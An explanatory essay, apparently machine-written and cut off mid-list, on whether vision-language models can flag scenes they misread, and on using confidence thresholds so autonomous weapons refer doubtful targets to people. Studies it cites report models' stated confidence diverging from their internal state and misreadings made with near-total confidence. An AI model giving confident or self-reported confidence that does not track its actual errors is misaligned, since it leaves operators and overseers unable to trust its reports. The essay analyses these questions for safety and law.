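# Whether vision-language models can recognize when they do not understand a scene

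## What it means for a model to know that it does not understand a scene

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, search image collections and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. Their mistaken answers are often as fluent and assured as their correct ones. Researchers therefore study not only how accurate a model is but also whether the model, or software attached to it, can separate the images it has read correctly from the ones it has not. This ability would matter a lot in a weapon, because a designer could let the machine act on the scenes it reads well and send the rest to a person.

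A drone might film three men digging beside a country road at dusk, with something long and dark on the ground next to them. An operator sends a frame to a VLM and asks, "What are these men doing?" If they are replacing a broken water pipe, the model would be right to answer "Three men are laying a pipe." If it instead answered "Three men are burying an explosive device," the error could get them killed in some uses of the model.

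### What counts as understanding

Here, a model "understands" a scene if it gives the interpretation that competent observers would give from the same evidence. Whether a machine has a mind is a separate question, and the answer makes no difference to an operator deciding whether to rely on the model's output.

Under this definition, observers can be wrong together. If ten experienced analysts all take the pipe for a rifle, a model that answers "rifle" has understood the frame in this sense but is still wrong about the world. The advantage is that researchers can measure whether a model meets the standard. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws part of its test from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Each question comes with answers from ten crowd workers and, where the answers differ, annotations of the likely reasons. If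 the analysts split between pipe-laying and bomb-laying, the competent reading is that the frame does not show which it is, so the correct answer is "I cannot tell".

A hallucination is output that asserts something the image does not support. The term once covered only invented objects. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how researchers extended it to wrong attributes and relations, and in some work to any inaccuracy. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, gave their annotators a short list of hallucination types. In the roadside scene, these would include inventing a parked van, calling a shovel a rifle, misreading the lettering on a jacket and miscounting the men as four.

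Some of their rules have odd consequences for the drone. They count any claim that can't be verified from the image as a hallucination, so "burying an explosive device" qualifies if the frame shows only digging, even if the men were in fact burying one. Hedged wording such as "it looks like" does not count, because they regard expressed uncertainty as desirable. They also judge only what the model asserts, so "Three men are digging beside a road" contains no hallucination even if it leaves out a child standing behind them, an omission that could matter more for a weapon than any invented detail.

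### From the frame to the sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that most current VLMs have the same three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. A typical encoder cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and adjusts each list based on the others. The adjusted lists are called visual tokens.

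*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image and token sizes for Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. The encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens are left, so each token represents a block 56 pixels wide. A man seen from a high-flying drone may be smaller than that, so the man, a shovel and a pipe could all end up in a single token.

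The language model receives the visual tokens along with the question and writes the answer one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. After "Three men are" it might assign 0.6 to "laying" and 0.2 to "burying". The software picks one, appends it and repeats. This basic loop has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the picture. Models that write out their reasoning first may produce phrases like "let me recheck", but they generate the rechecking through the same loop.

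### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, prompted models to answer a question and add a whole number from 0 to 100. This method needs no access to the model's workings, but the stated confidence is generated text like the rest of the answer and may depend little on how the model reached that answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, let a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, reason about an image, then hid part of that reasoning from it before asking how confident it was. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, but rose again when they hid all of it. They also found that in 78.5% of the places where the model had written things like "wait" or "I made a mistake", its confidence just before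 and just after the expression of doubt differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Internal confidence skips the asking. It comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Ferdous took the plain average:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and each p is the probability of the token that the model wrote. If "laying a pipe" came out with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, internal confidence is 0.8. Averaging has a weakness here, because the only real choice was "laying", at 0.6, and the two easy words after it raised the score. For multiple-choice questions, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner measure in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, comparing only the probabilities of the option labels, rescaled to sum to one. Both methods require access to the probabilities, which some companies withhold, so Wang and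 colleagues could not compute such scores for Google's closed Gemini models.

A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Wang and colleagues drew ten answers per input. One of their scores, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning, so that "laying a pipe" and "installing a water line" count as one answer, and measures uncertainty by how widely the answers spread across the groups. The score is low if all ten answers describe a pipe, and much higher if six describe a pipe and four describe a bomb.

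### Four ways to fail on the same road

**Evidence is missing** when a truck hides the men, the frame never arrived, or the question is about something no picture of the road could show, such as what already lies under the soil. The right response is that the image does not contain the answer.

**Degraded evidence.** The men are in the frame, but darkness, dust or motion blur has removed the detail that would distinguish a pipe from a rifle. This failure comes in degrees, and the point where it begins depends on the observer. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) started with images whose subject a given model recognized, meaning that it answered yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. They then degraded the images with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution until recognition failed, so the breaking point is specific to that model.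 If the analysts can still make out the pipe in light too dim for the model, then the model has misread a legible scene by the standard of competent observers.

**Ambiguity.** The frame is sharp and the metal tube is plainly visible, but men with a tube and a hole beside a road fit a repair crew and a bomb team equally well. A better camera would not help, but another ten minutes of watching or a call to the water company might. Wang and colleagues have a related category, cross-modal uncertainty. On eight of the nine VLMs they tested, uncertainty scores were worst at telling this category apart from ordinary inputs. It only loosely matches the drone's roadside case, where the scene itself is ambiguous. In 113 of the category's 122 items, the question is ambiguous because it could refer to more than one thing in the picture, and in the other nine the evidence is absent.

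**Misreading.** The light is good, all ten analysts say pipe, and the model answers that the men are burying a bomb.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. An operator can move the drone if the evidence is missing, wait for daylight or switch to a thermal camera if it is degraded, and keep watching if the scene is ambiguous. A second frame of the same quality does little to correct a misreading, since nothing was wrong with the first. Vo and colleagues divide misreadings into cases where the model fails to recognize the object and cases where it recognizes the object but gets a fact about it wrong. In a proof-of-concept experiment, they predicted the type of failure before the model answered and sent each question to the matching remedy, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points.

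### Why a misreading is the hardest to notice

When evidence is missing or degraded, the input itself shows the problem. A few lines of code can detect a dark frame, for example. Ambiguity is often detectable too, because the model's repeated answers may split between the defensible readings. A misreading may produce no such sign. The image can be clear and the question sensible, yet the model may assign nearly all the probability to a wrong answer. In that case, the model can signal a problem only if something inside it registers the mismatch between the picture and the answer.

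Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, gives six example images on which three VLMs denied objects that were plainly visible, got colours wrong or made similar errors, all with internal confidence above 0.99. Blurring the part of the image the question was about hardly changed their answers. Zhang then examined 83 images where blurring had this little effect, across six models. A simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output could distinguish the blurred image from the clear one 72 to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but the model's preferred answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the images.

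So the encoder had picked up the difference, but most of it never reached the answer. A mismatch may therefore register somewhere in the model too, although detecting a blur is very different from detecting an error. For one of the six models, the contrast is partly a result of how Zhang chose the 83 images, which were selected because they had little effect on that model. The other five models behaved similarly.

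Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reliably expose its errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied what they call self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in all fifteen further attempts. A detector based on agreement separated these errors from correct answers about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning. For one model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Both studies used text-only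 questions, so applying their findings to the drone is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one because a VLM writes its answers in the same way.

A second, different model is an obvious outside check, but the evidence for it is mixed. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model was consistently wrong and found that a larger model from another family consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging, but their questions had no images. Zhang found that pictures that don't change one VLM's answer tend not to change another's, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models, and the six examples above fooled all three models. Two VLMs looking at the roadside are probably less independent than two language models answering trivia.

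### Acting on a score

Abstention means declining to answer, and deferral means abstaining and passing the decision to a person. Both usually rely on a threshold. The system acts when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains or defers. A stricter threshold reduces the share of cases the system handles (its coverage) and is meant to reduce its error rate on those cases (its selective risk) as well. The law of armed conflict has a rule for doubt about whether someone is a civilian, and a machine could follow that rule with a threshold only if the doubt produced a low score. If a system misreads the road but its score is high, it acts when it should have deferred, an error called a missed deferral.

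A score can be good in two senses, and it can be good in one but not the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

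Suppose a model interprets 90 of 100 roadside scenes correctly and reports 90% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect. AUROC compares the confidence on each of the 90 right answers with the confidence on each of the 10 wrong ones. All 900 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers, because a threshold at or below 90% lets the system act on all 100 scenes and a higher one defers them all.

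The most common summary of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), gives this model full marks. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence; ten bins of equal width are typical. In each bin, take the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

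The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. The roadside model's answers all fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.90, so its ECE is zero. A second model misreads the same ten scenes but gives 99% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069.

| | Always says 90% | Says 99% or 60% |
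| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes read correctly | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.069 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| What a threshold can do | defer everything or nothing | defer exactly the ten errors |

Of the two models, only the one with the worse ECE could refer the right cases to a person. ECE doesn't measure this ability because it compares average confidence with average accuracy within each bin, and those averages can match even when nothing distinguishes the errors in the bin from the correct answers.

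*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a case very close to the first column. A small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, identified dishes in 100 food photographs, some clean and some artificially degraded, and was right about 90% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. Its internal confidence on the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better AUROC, 0.95. Anyone choosing between the two scores by ECE would have picked stated confidence, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Dang and colleagues measured a milder version of this in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a general multiple-choice test. Its stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than its internal confidence (ECE 0.060 against 0.076) but much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.70 against 0.91).

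Internal confidence does not always rank answers better than stated confidence. On a harder test of professional knowledge, Dang and colleagues found that the internal confidence of one small model, InternVL2.5-4B, ranked its answers worse than chance, at 0.32, while its stated confidence reached 0.78. These experiments all tested older models on multiple-choice questions, and none used drone footage.

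AUROC can also make a model look better than it is. Training can greatly reduce ECE; *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a drop from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL models. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve a low ECE just by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking anything about the case at hand. Suppose the drone's model reads 95 of 100 daylight scenes correctly and always gives 95% confidence by day, and reads 60 of 100 dusk scenes correctly and always gives 60% at dusk. Its ECE is zero. Its AUROC over all 200 scenes is 0.75, but only because it scores daylight scenes higher than dusk scenes. Among the daylight scenes alone, its AUROC is 0.5. The five daylight misreadings get the same 95% score as the correct daylight readings, so any threshold that lets the system act by day lets it act on all five.

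## The proposal that a weapon should refer doubtful cases to a person

One of the oldest objections to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, is that machines misread human situations. Putting a confidence threshold in the weapon is a reply to this objection. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early campaign report, Human Rights Watch imagined a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognize a game and a frightened parent, but a machine in the soldier's place might detect two armed figures and a third running towards it.

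Supporters of this proposal accept that machines will misread scenes like this, but argue that a weapon doesn't have to interpret them. It could attack what it recognizes clearly, such as a tank in an open field, and let a person decide about the mother, the children and the three men with the pipe. Even a mediocre model might be safe to use if it gave a warning whenever it failed, though it would refer a lot of cases. It could be safer than a much better model that failed rarely but without warning.

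Existing weapons already use each of the two modes this proposal would combine. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator makes the final decision on every target. Used this way, the Altius has zero coverage in the terms of selective prediction, because the model decides no targets on its own. Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to dive into, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without referring any to a person. The proposed weapon would switch between these two modes from one target to the next, depending on the model's own confidence.

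### Five things that have to be true

The reply works only if all of these hold:

1. The software detects that it has failed to understand the scene.
2. It does so in time to hold fire.
3. The weapon can reach a person.
4. That person can judge the scene better than the machine did, from what the machine passes on.
5. Holding fire in the meantime is acceptable.

Most research on vision-language models bears on detecting doubtful cases. Theoretical results limit what any abstention rule can guarantee. Experiments with missing images, with fog and darkness, and with clear pictures that models misread measure how often confidence drops when it should. Other studies examine the models' internals for uncertainty that their answers don't express. A weapon could catch a blank frame, which is easy, and still miss confident misreadings like Zhang's examples, which would exceed almost any confidence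 threshold.

The timing of a warning gets less attention. A model's internal confidence is available as soon as it answers, but asking it the same question ten times takes roughly ten times the computing, and a small drone has little computing power. Scenes also change after the model has judged them. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so even a well-founded judgment about the formation is out of date. The record of fielded target recognition systems, and of people taking over from automation at short notice, is the best evidence on whether a warning comes early enough to use.

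Referring doubtful cases to a person requires a communication link, and militaries want autonomy partly so that weapons can work without one. The V2U's onboard sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and detonate on impact even after losing the pilot's signal. When the link is down, a weapon can decline to fire, but it can't ask anyone. An enemy who knew this could disarm the weapon by jamming it, which gives its owners a reason to let it fire anyway. Experiments on image understanding can't settle this problem, because it depends on radios and on what the commander allows when the radios fail.

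Even if the link works, the person who answers may be a weak check. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares weapons that fire on their own identifications with software that only advises people. In an autonomous weapon, a false identification can lead straight to an attack. With advisory software, it does harm only if a person acts on it, but people tend to over-rely on machine output (automation bias) and can passively approve whatever the system recommends. A weapon that refers doubtful cases to a person acts as advisory software in those cases, so it has the same problem.

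The operator's decision also depends on what the weapon sends her. If she receives the caption "three men burying an explosive device, confidence 62%", she starts from the model's misreading. If she receives only an ambiguous frame, she can't resolve the doubt from it either. Bad information can mislead people even when no autonomous weapon is involved. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts how American forces, early in the 2026 war with Iran, mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. An operator who received that label with a request for approval would have had little reason to refuse. Experiments on people are needed to find out how well they decide after a handover.

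Whether holding fire is acceptable is a military and moral judgment that depends on the weapon's job. A drone that hunts tanks loses a target by waiting but may find another, whereas a ship that waits while missiles approach may sink. Deferral is therefore much better suited to offensive weapons that can wait than to close defence, where militaries also have the strongest case for automatic fire. A better confidence score would make a weapon hold fire less often, but it would not make holding fire more acceptable.

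### The rule of doubt in the law of war

Deferral looks like a natural way to follow existing rules about doubt. Under article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt whether the person is one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

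Article 57(2) adds a duty to act on uncertainty before an attack causes harm. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The men on the roadside fall under article 50(1). A school bus that a weapon mistakes for a tank fits the duty to verify better than it fits article 52(3), which is worded for cases where the attacker knows what a civilian object is but is unsure how people are using it.

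Lawyers disagree about how much doubt makes an attack unlawful. Read literally, the articles would forbid an attack whenever there is any doubt, and soldiers almost always have some. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States never joined the protocol. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

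Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, takes a middle position in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He cites the articles as barring attacks where there is doubt, but argues that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments based on what combatants know or should know at the time, rather than absolute certainty.

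None of these readings sets a numerical threshold, so an engineer implementing the rule of doubt cannot tell from the treaty whether 90% or 99% confidence is enough.

Trumbull stresses that the obligations apply to people, who cannot delegate them to machines, so a confidence score of 0.99 does not remove legal doubt. A commander who knows from test reports that the weapon is often wrong at 0.99 has reason to doubt even when the weapon's confidence score is high. Before launch, she needs to know how often the weapon is wrong without raising an alarm.

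### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the official text closest to the proposal. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Senior officials must verify that the design meets these requirements before they approve most autonomous weapons for formal development.

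This resembles deferral but has a different trigger. A clock and a satellite positioning receiver can establish that a weapon has run out of time or left its area, and neither requires the weapon to assess its own understanding. The sentence doesn't mention doubt about what the target is, though a commander could perhaps write a minimum confidence into the "operational constraints". Even then, a weapon that misread the roadside with high confidence would be within its time limit, inside its area and above its confidence threshold, so none of these constraints would stop it.

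The directive requires reviewers to check that the target selection logic and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets", which would include the bus and the repair crew, but it does not specify how. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The definition explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that referred every case to a person would therefore be safer than the directive requires, but might be useless to its buyers.

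The January 2023 text may no longer be in force. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and reviewed annually after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

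Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than its wording. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, observed that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. Both versions call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this standard has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with the setting. A weapon could meet the standard by deferring often or, in some settings, without ever deferring to a person.

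### A hundred school buses

Trumbull considers a hypothetical drone that loiters over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into the ones it finds. In tests it recognizes armoured vehicles 99% of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He thinks this looks legally problematic at first sight, because destroying one armoured vehicle is a modest gain compared with killing a bus full of children.

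Suppose the drone comes across 100 school buses, misreads ten of them, and strikes all ten. Now suppose it can refer doubtful cases to a person who always recognizes a bus.

| | No deferral | Deferral catches nine of the ten | Deferral catches one of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buses misread as armoured vehicles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Misread buses referred to a person | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Buses struck | 10 | 1 | 9 |

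The model is equally accurate in all three columns. If the drone also met 900 armoured vehicles and recognized 891 of them, it would be right about 981 of 1,000 objects, or 98.1%, whichever column it belonged to. What separates one dead busload from nine is the rate of missed deferrals, m in this formula:

buses struck = B × e × m

Here B is the number of buses the drone meets, e is the share it misreads, and m is the share of misread buses it fails to refer. With B = 100 and e = 0.1, the deferral mechanism that works leaves 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 misread bus unreferred, and the one that mostly fails leaves 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.

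A more accurate model can therefore do more harm. Suppose engineers retrain the model and halve its error rate on buses, to one in twenty, but all the remaining errors are confident. The drone now strikes 100 × 0.05 × 1 = 5 buses, compared with one for the less accurate model with good deferral, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the more harmful drone.

A system can achieve a low m by deferring everything, so m means little unless coverage is reported with it. If catching nine misread buses also meant referring 40 of every 100 armoured vehicles, an operator watching several drones might start approving requests without checking them carefully. The table also makes deferral look better than it is by assuming a perfect operator. If she approved strikes on two of the nine buses referred to her, the total would be three strikes rather than one.

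Defenders of deferral can reply that one bus, or three, is far better than ten, and that nobody demands perfection of other weapons. Trumbull makes a similar point about long-range weapons, since circumstances can change between launch and detonation. The argument is reasonable, but it needs a measured value of m for the actual weapon in conditions like those it will face, because without one nobody knows which column of the table applies.

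### Limits on time, place and target

Trumbull's own remedy depends on how the commander plans the attack, not on the drone's confidence. The commander would fly the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. Because buses generally spend the night in school car parks, the commander would also find out where the schools are and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet away from them. In a town, the commander could also choose a smaller munition to protect people near a correctly identified vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed similar legal limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and at what scale.

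In the formula, these measures reduce B. If 95 of the 100 buses are parked inside the exclusion zones, the drone meets five and strikes one every two nights on average, even if it cannot detect its own errors. Fewer of those strikes would kill anyone. The great advantage of these measures is that a commander can check a map and a clock before launch, but she has to trust the confidence score. These limits also fit what the directive already says about time and area.

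They have weaknesses of their own. An empty school bus is still a civilian object. The example assumes the error rate stays at one in ten, but darkness could well raise it, depending on the sensors. Maps go out of date, and strikes like the one on the Iranian school can follow. Above all, the method relies on civilian objects being in predictable places. This suits school buses unusually well, but not repair crews, who go wherever a pipe has burst.

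Limiting the type of target can do more. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters by homing in on their signals, so it doesn't need to interpret what people are doing. The stricter the limit on targets, the less the weapon needs a model that interprets scenes, and the less it matters whether such a model can detect its own errors. Deferral matters most when people are targeted for their behaviour, such as digging beside a road. Misreadings are also most likely to look reasonable in those cases.

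A military could use both the limits and deferral. If the system encountered five buses a night, misidentified one in ten, and failed to defer on one in ten of those errors, it would strike an average of 0.05 buses a night. This calculation holds only if both rates stay the same inside the limits, and they may not, because a bus on the road at midnight may be unusual in other ways.

### Where states, campaigners and developers stand

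Governments have mostly argued over general standards of human control, which do not settle whether a weapon should refer doubtful cases to a person. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several of these standards, including the United Kingdom's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A weapon that refers doubtful cases to a person could satisfy any of these standards, but none of them limits how many such cases the weapon may fail to refer.

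Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields, though he would also like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego is less confident. His letter to the Pentagon asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis (Gallego, 2026). He told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Referring doubtful cases to a person only partly addresses that worry, because the weapon would still kill without human involvement in the cases it did not flag.

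For the same reason, it would not satisfy the campaigners. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants an international treaty and national laws that prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. It also points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively, so even a strict deferral rule in the directive would not apply to those drones.

AI developers entered the argument in February 2026, when Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over issues including the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he allowed that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection is about reliability rather than principle, so a deferral mechanism shown to work would answer much of it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the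 Pentagon at about the same time and published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. How much the clause rules out depends on the policy, and the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

Developers may have little say over how a military uses a model's uncertainty. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has an obvious reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But if a developer discovered after delivery that its model was misidentifying repair crews as bomb teams with high confidence, it could not raise the threshold without the government's approval.

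## What theory says can be guaranteed about abstention

Since the 1950s, engineers have tried to bound the errors of machines that can abstain, starting with character recognizers. Current methods can guarantee an average error rate for almost any model if the scenes it is used on resemble those used to set its abstention threshold. Proofs show that no method can offer the same guarantee for every new kind of scene without further assumptions.

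### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

Suppose a system meets N scenes, decides a of them itself and defers the rest. Of the scenes it decides, it misreads k. Then:

coverage = a / N

selective risk = k / a

Leaving a bus alone and striking a tank both count as decisions here. In the school bus example, the drone that refers nine of its ten misread buses, and nothing else, decides 91 of 100, so its coverage is 91% and its selective risk is 1/91, or 1.1%. The drone that refers only one of the ten has 99% coverage and a selective risk of 9/99, or 9.1%.

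A model can have a low selective risk and still have a high rate of missed deferrals. If it misreads 10 scenes in 10,000 and defers none of them, its selective risk is 0.1%, but it has missed every deferral it should have made. This matters because the guarantees described below limit selective risk.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (vertical) against coverage (horizontal). At the right-hand end the system decides everything, so the height of the curve is the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold moves the system to the left. If errors tend to have low scores, the curve falls towards zero. If the score is useless, the curve stays flat, because the system defers right and wrong readings in equal proportion. Confident misreadings keep the risk from falling to zero at the left-hand end, because when some errors have the highest scores of all, no threshold removes them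 until it has removed nearly everything else.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study this trade-off for models that answer questions about images. Its most accurate model got about 70% of the questions right, with partial credit for answers that only a few human annotators had given. The table shows the share of questions that model could answer at four tolerated error rates.

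| Tolerated error rate | Coverage using internal confidence | Coverage using a trained selector | Coverage with perfect abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 16% | 66% |
| 5% | 34% | 38% | 72% |
| 10% | 54% | 56% | 78% |
| 20% | 82% | 83% | 88% |

The selector is a small additional network that uses the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer to predict whether the answer is right. It raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 15.6% but made little difference at 20% risk. With a selector that received only the image or only the question, the model could answer almost nothing at 1% risk, so neither input alone was enough to predict errors.

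Better accuracy didn't always help either. When models used their internal confidence to decide when to abstain, one that was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best could answer slightly more questions at 1% risk. These models are far weaker than current ones and the numbers are out of date, but the steep loss of coverage at low error rates also appears in work from 2026.

### When deferring is worth its cost

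Where on the curve should a weapon operate? Let an error cost E, a deferral cost D and a correct decision nothing. If the probability that the system has misread a scene is p, acting costs p × E on average, while deferring costs D. Deferring is therefore cheaper when:

p > D / E

Under Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a system should defer whenever its probability of error exceeds the harm of deferring divided by the harm of an error. If a delay is half as bad as an error, as it might be for a ship under missile attack, the ship should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If striking a repair crew is a thousand times as bad as bothering an operator, the drone should act only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

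At that level, small errors in the confidence score can make acting much worse than deferring. If the score is 99.9% but the model is right only 99.8% of the time, the expected loss from acting is twice the loss from deferring. If the model is right 99% of the time, the expected loss from acting is ten times the loss from deferring. An expected calibration error of 0.01 would be excellent in the studies described earlier, but it is ten times the gap between 99.9% and certainty. The confidence score has to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point or better, and checking that takes thousands of labelled scenes of a kind that may be rare, such as men digging beside a road at dusk.

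Chow also found that the error rate of an optimum system can be calculated from its rejection rate alone. When the threshold rises from 99.8% to 99.9%, the newly rejected cases must have an error rate between 0.1% and 0.2%, and adding up such slices gives the error rate of the whole. A weapon could use this method to estimate its own error rate in the field without labelled frames, but only if its probabilities are exact.

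Chow's rule depends on the same condition. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. For example, a drone that is overconfident about armoured vehicles but not buses could use a stricter threshold for "armoured vehicle".

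A model that writes sentences may not supply a usable probability that they are correct. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, point out that the set of possible captions is unlimited and that many of them mean the same thing. The probability a model assigns to the words "three men are laying a pipe" is therefore not the probability that the men are laying a pipe. The researchers instead use a separate, smaller model to score how well a caption fits its image, with help from a reference collection of captioned pictures. This improved the risk-coverage trade-off, which depends on ranking good captions above bad ones, but a good ranking doesn't establish which score corresponds to a 99.9% chance of being correct.

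### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods get around this problem by measuring errors directly. The score can be badly calibrated, because nobody has to interpret it as a probability. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use a version for VLMs that would work like this on the drone:

1. Collect calibration scenes, meaning frames for which people have established the correct reading. They must be separate from the model's training data.
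2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. Run the model on every scene, and record its score and whether it was right.
4. At each threshold, count the scenes that pass and the errors among them. From these two numbers, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, defer everything.

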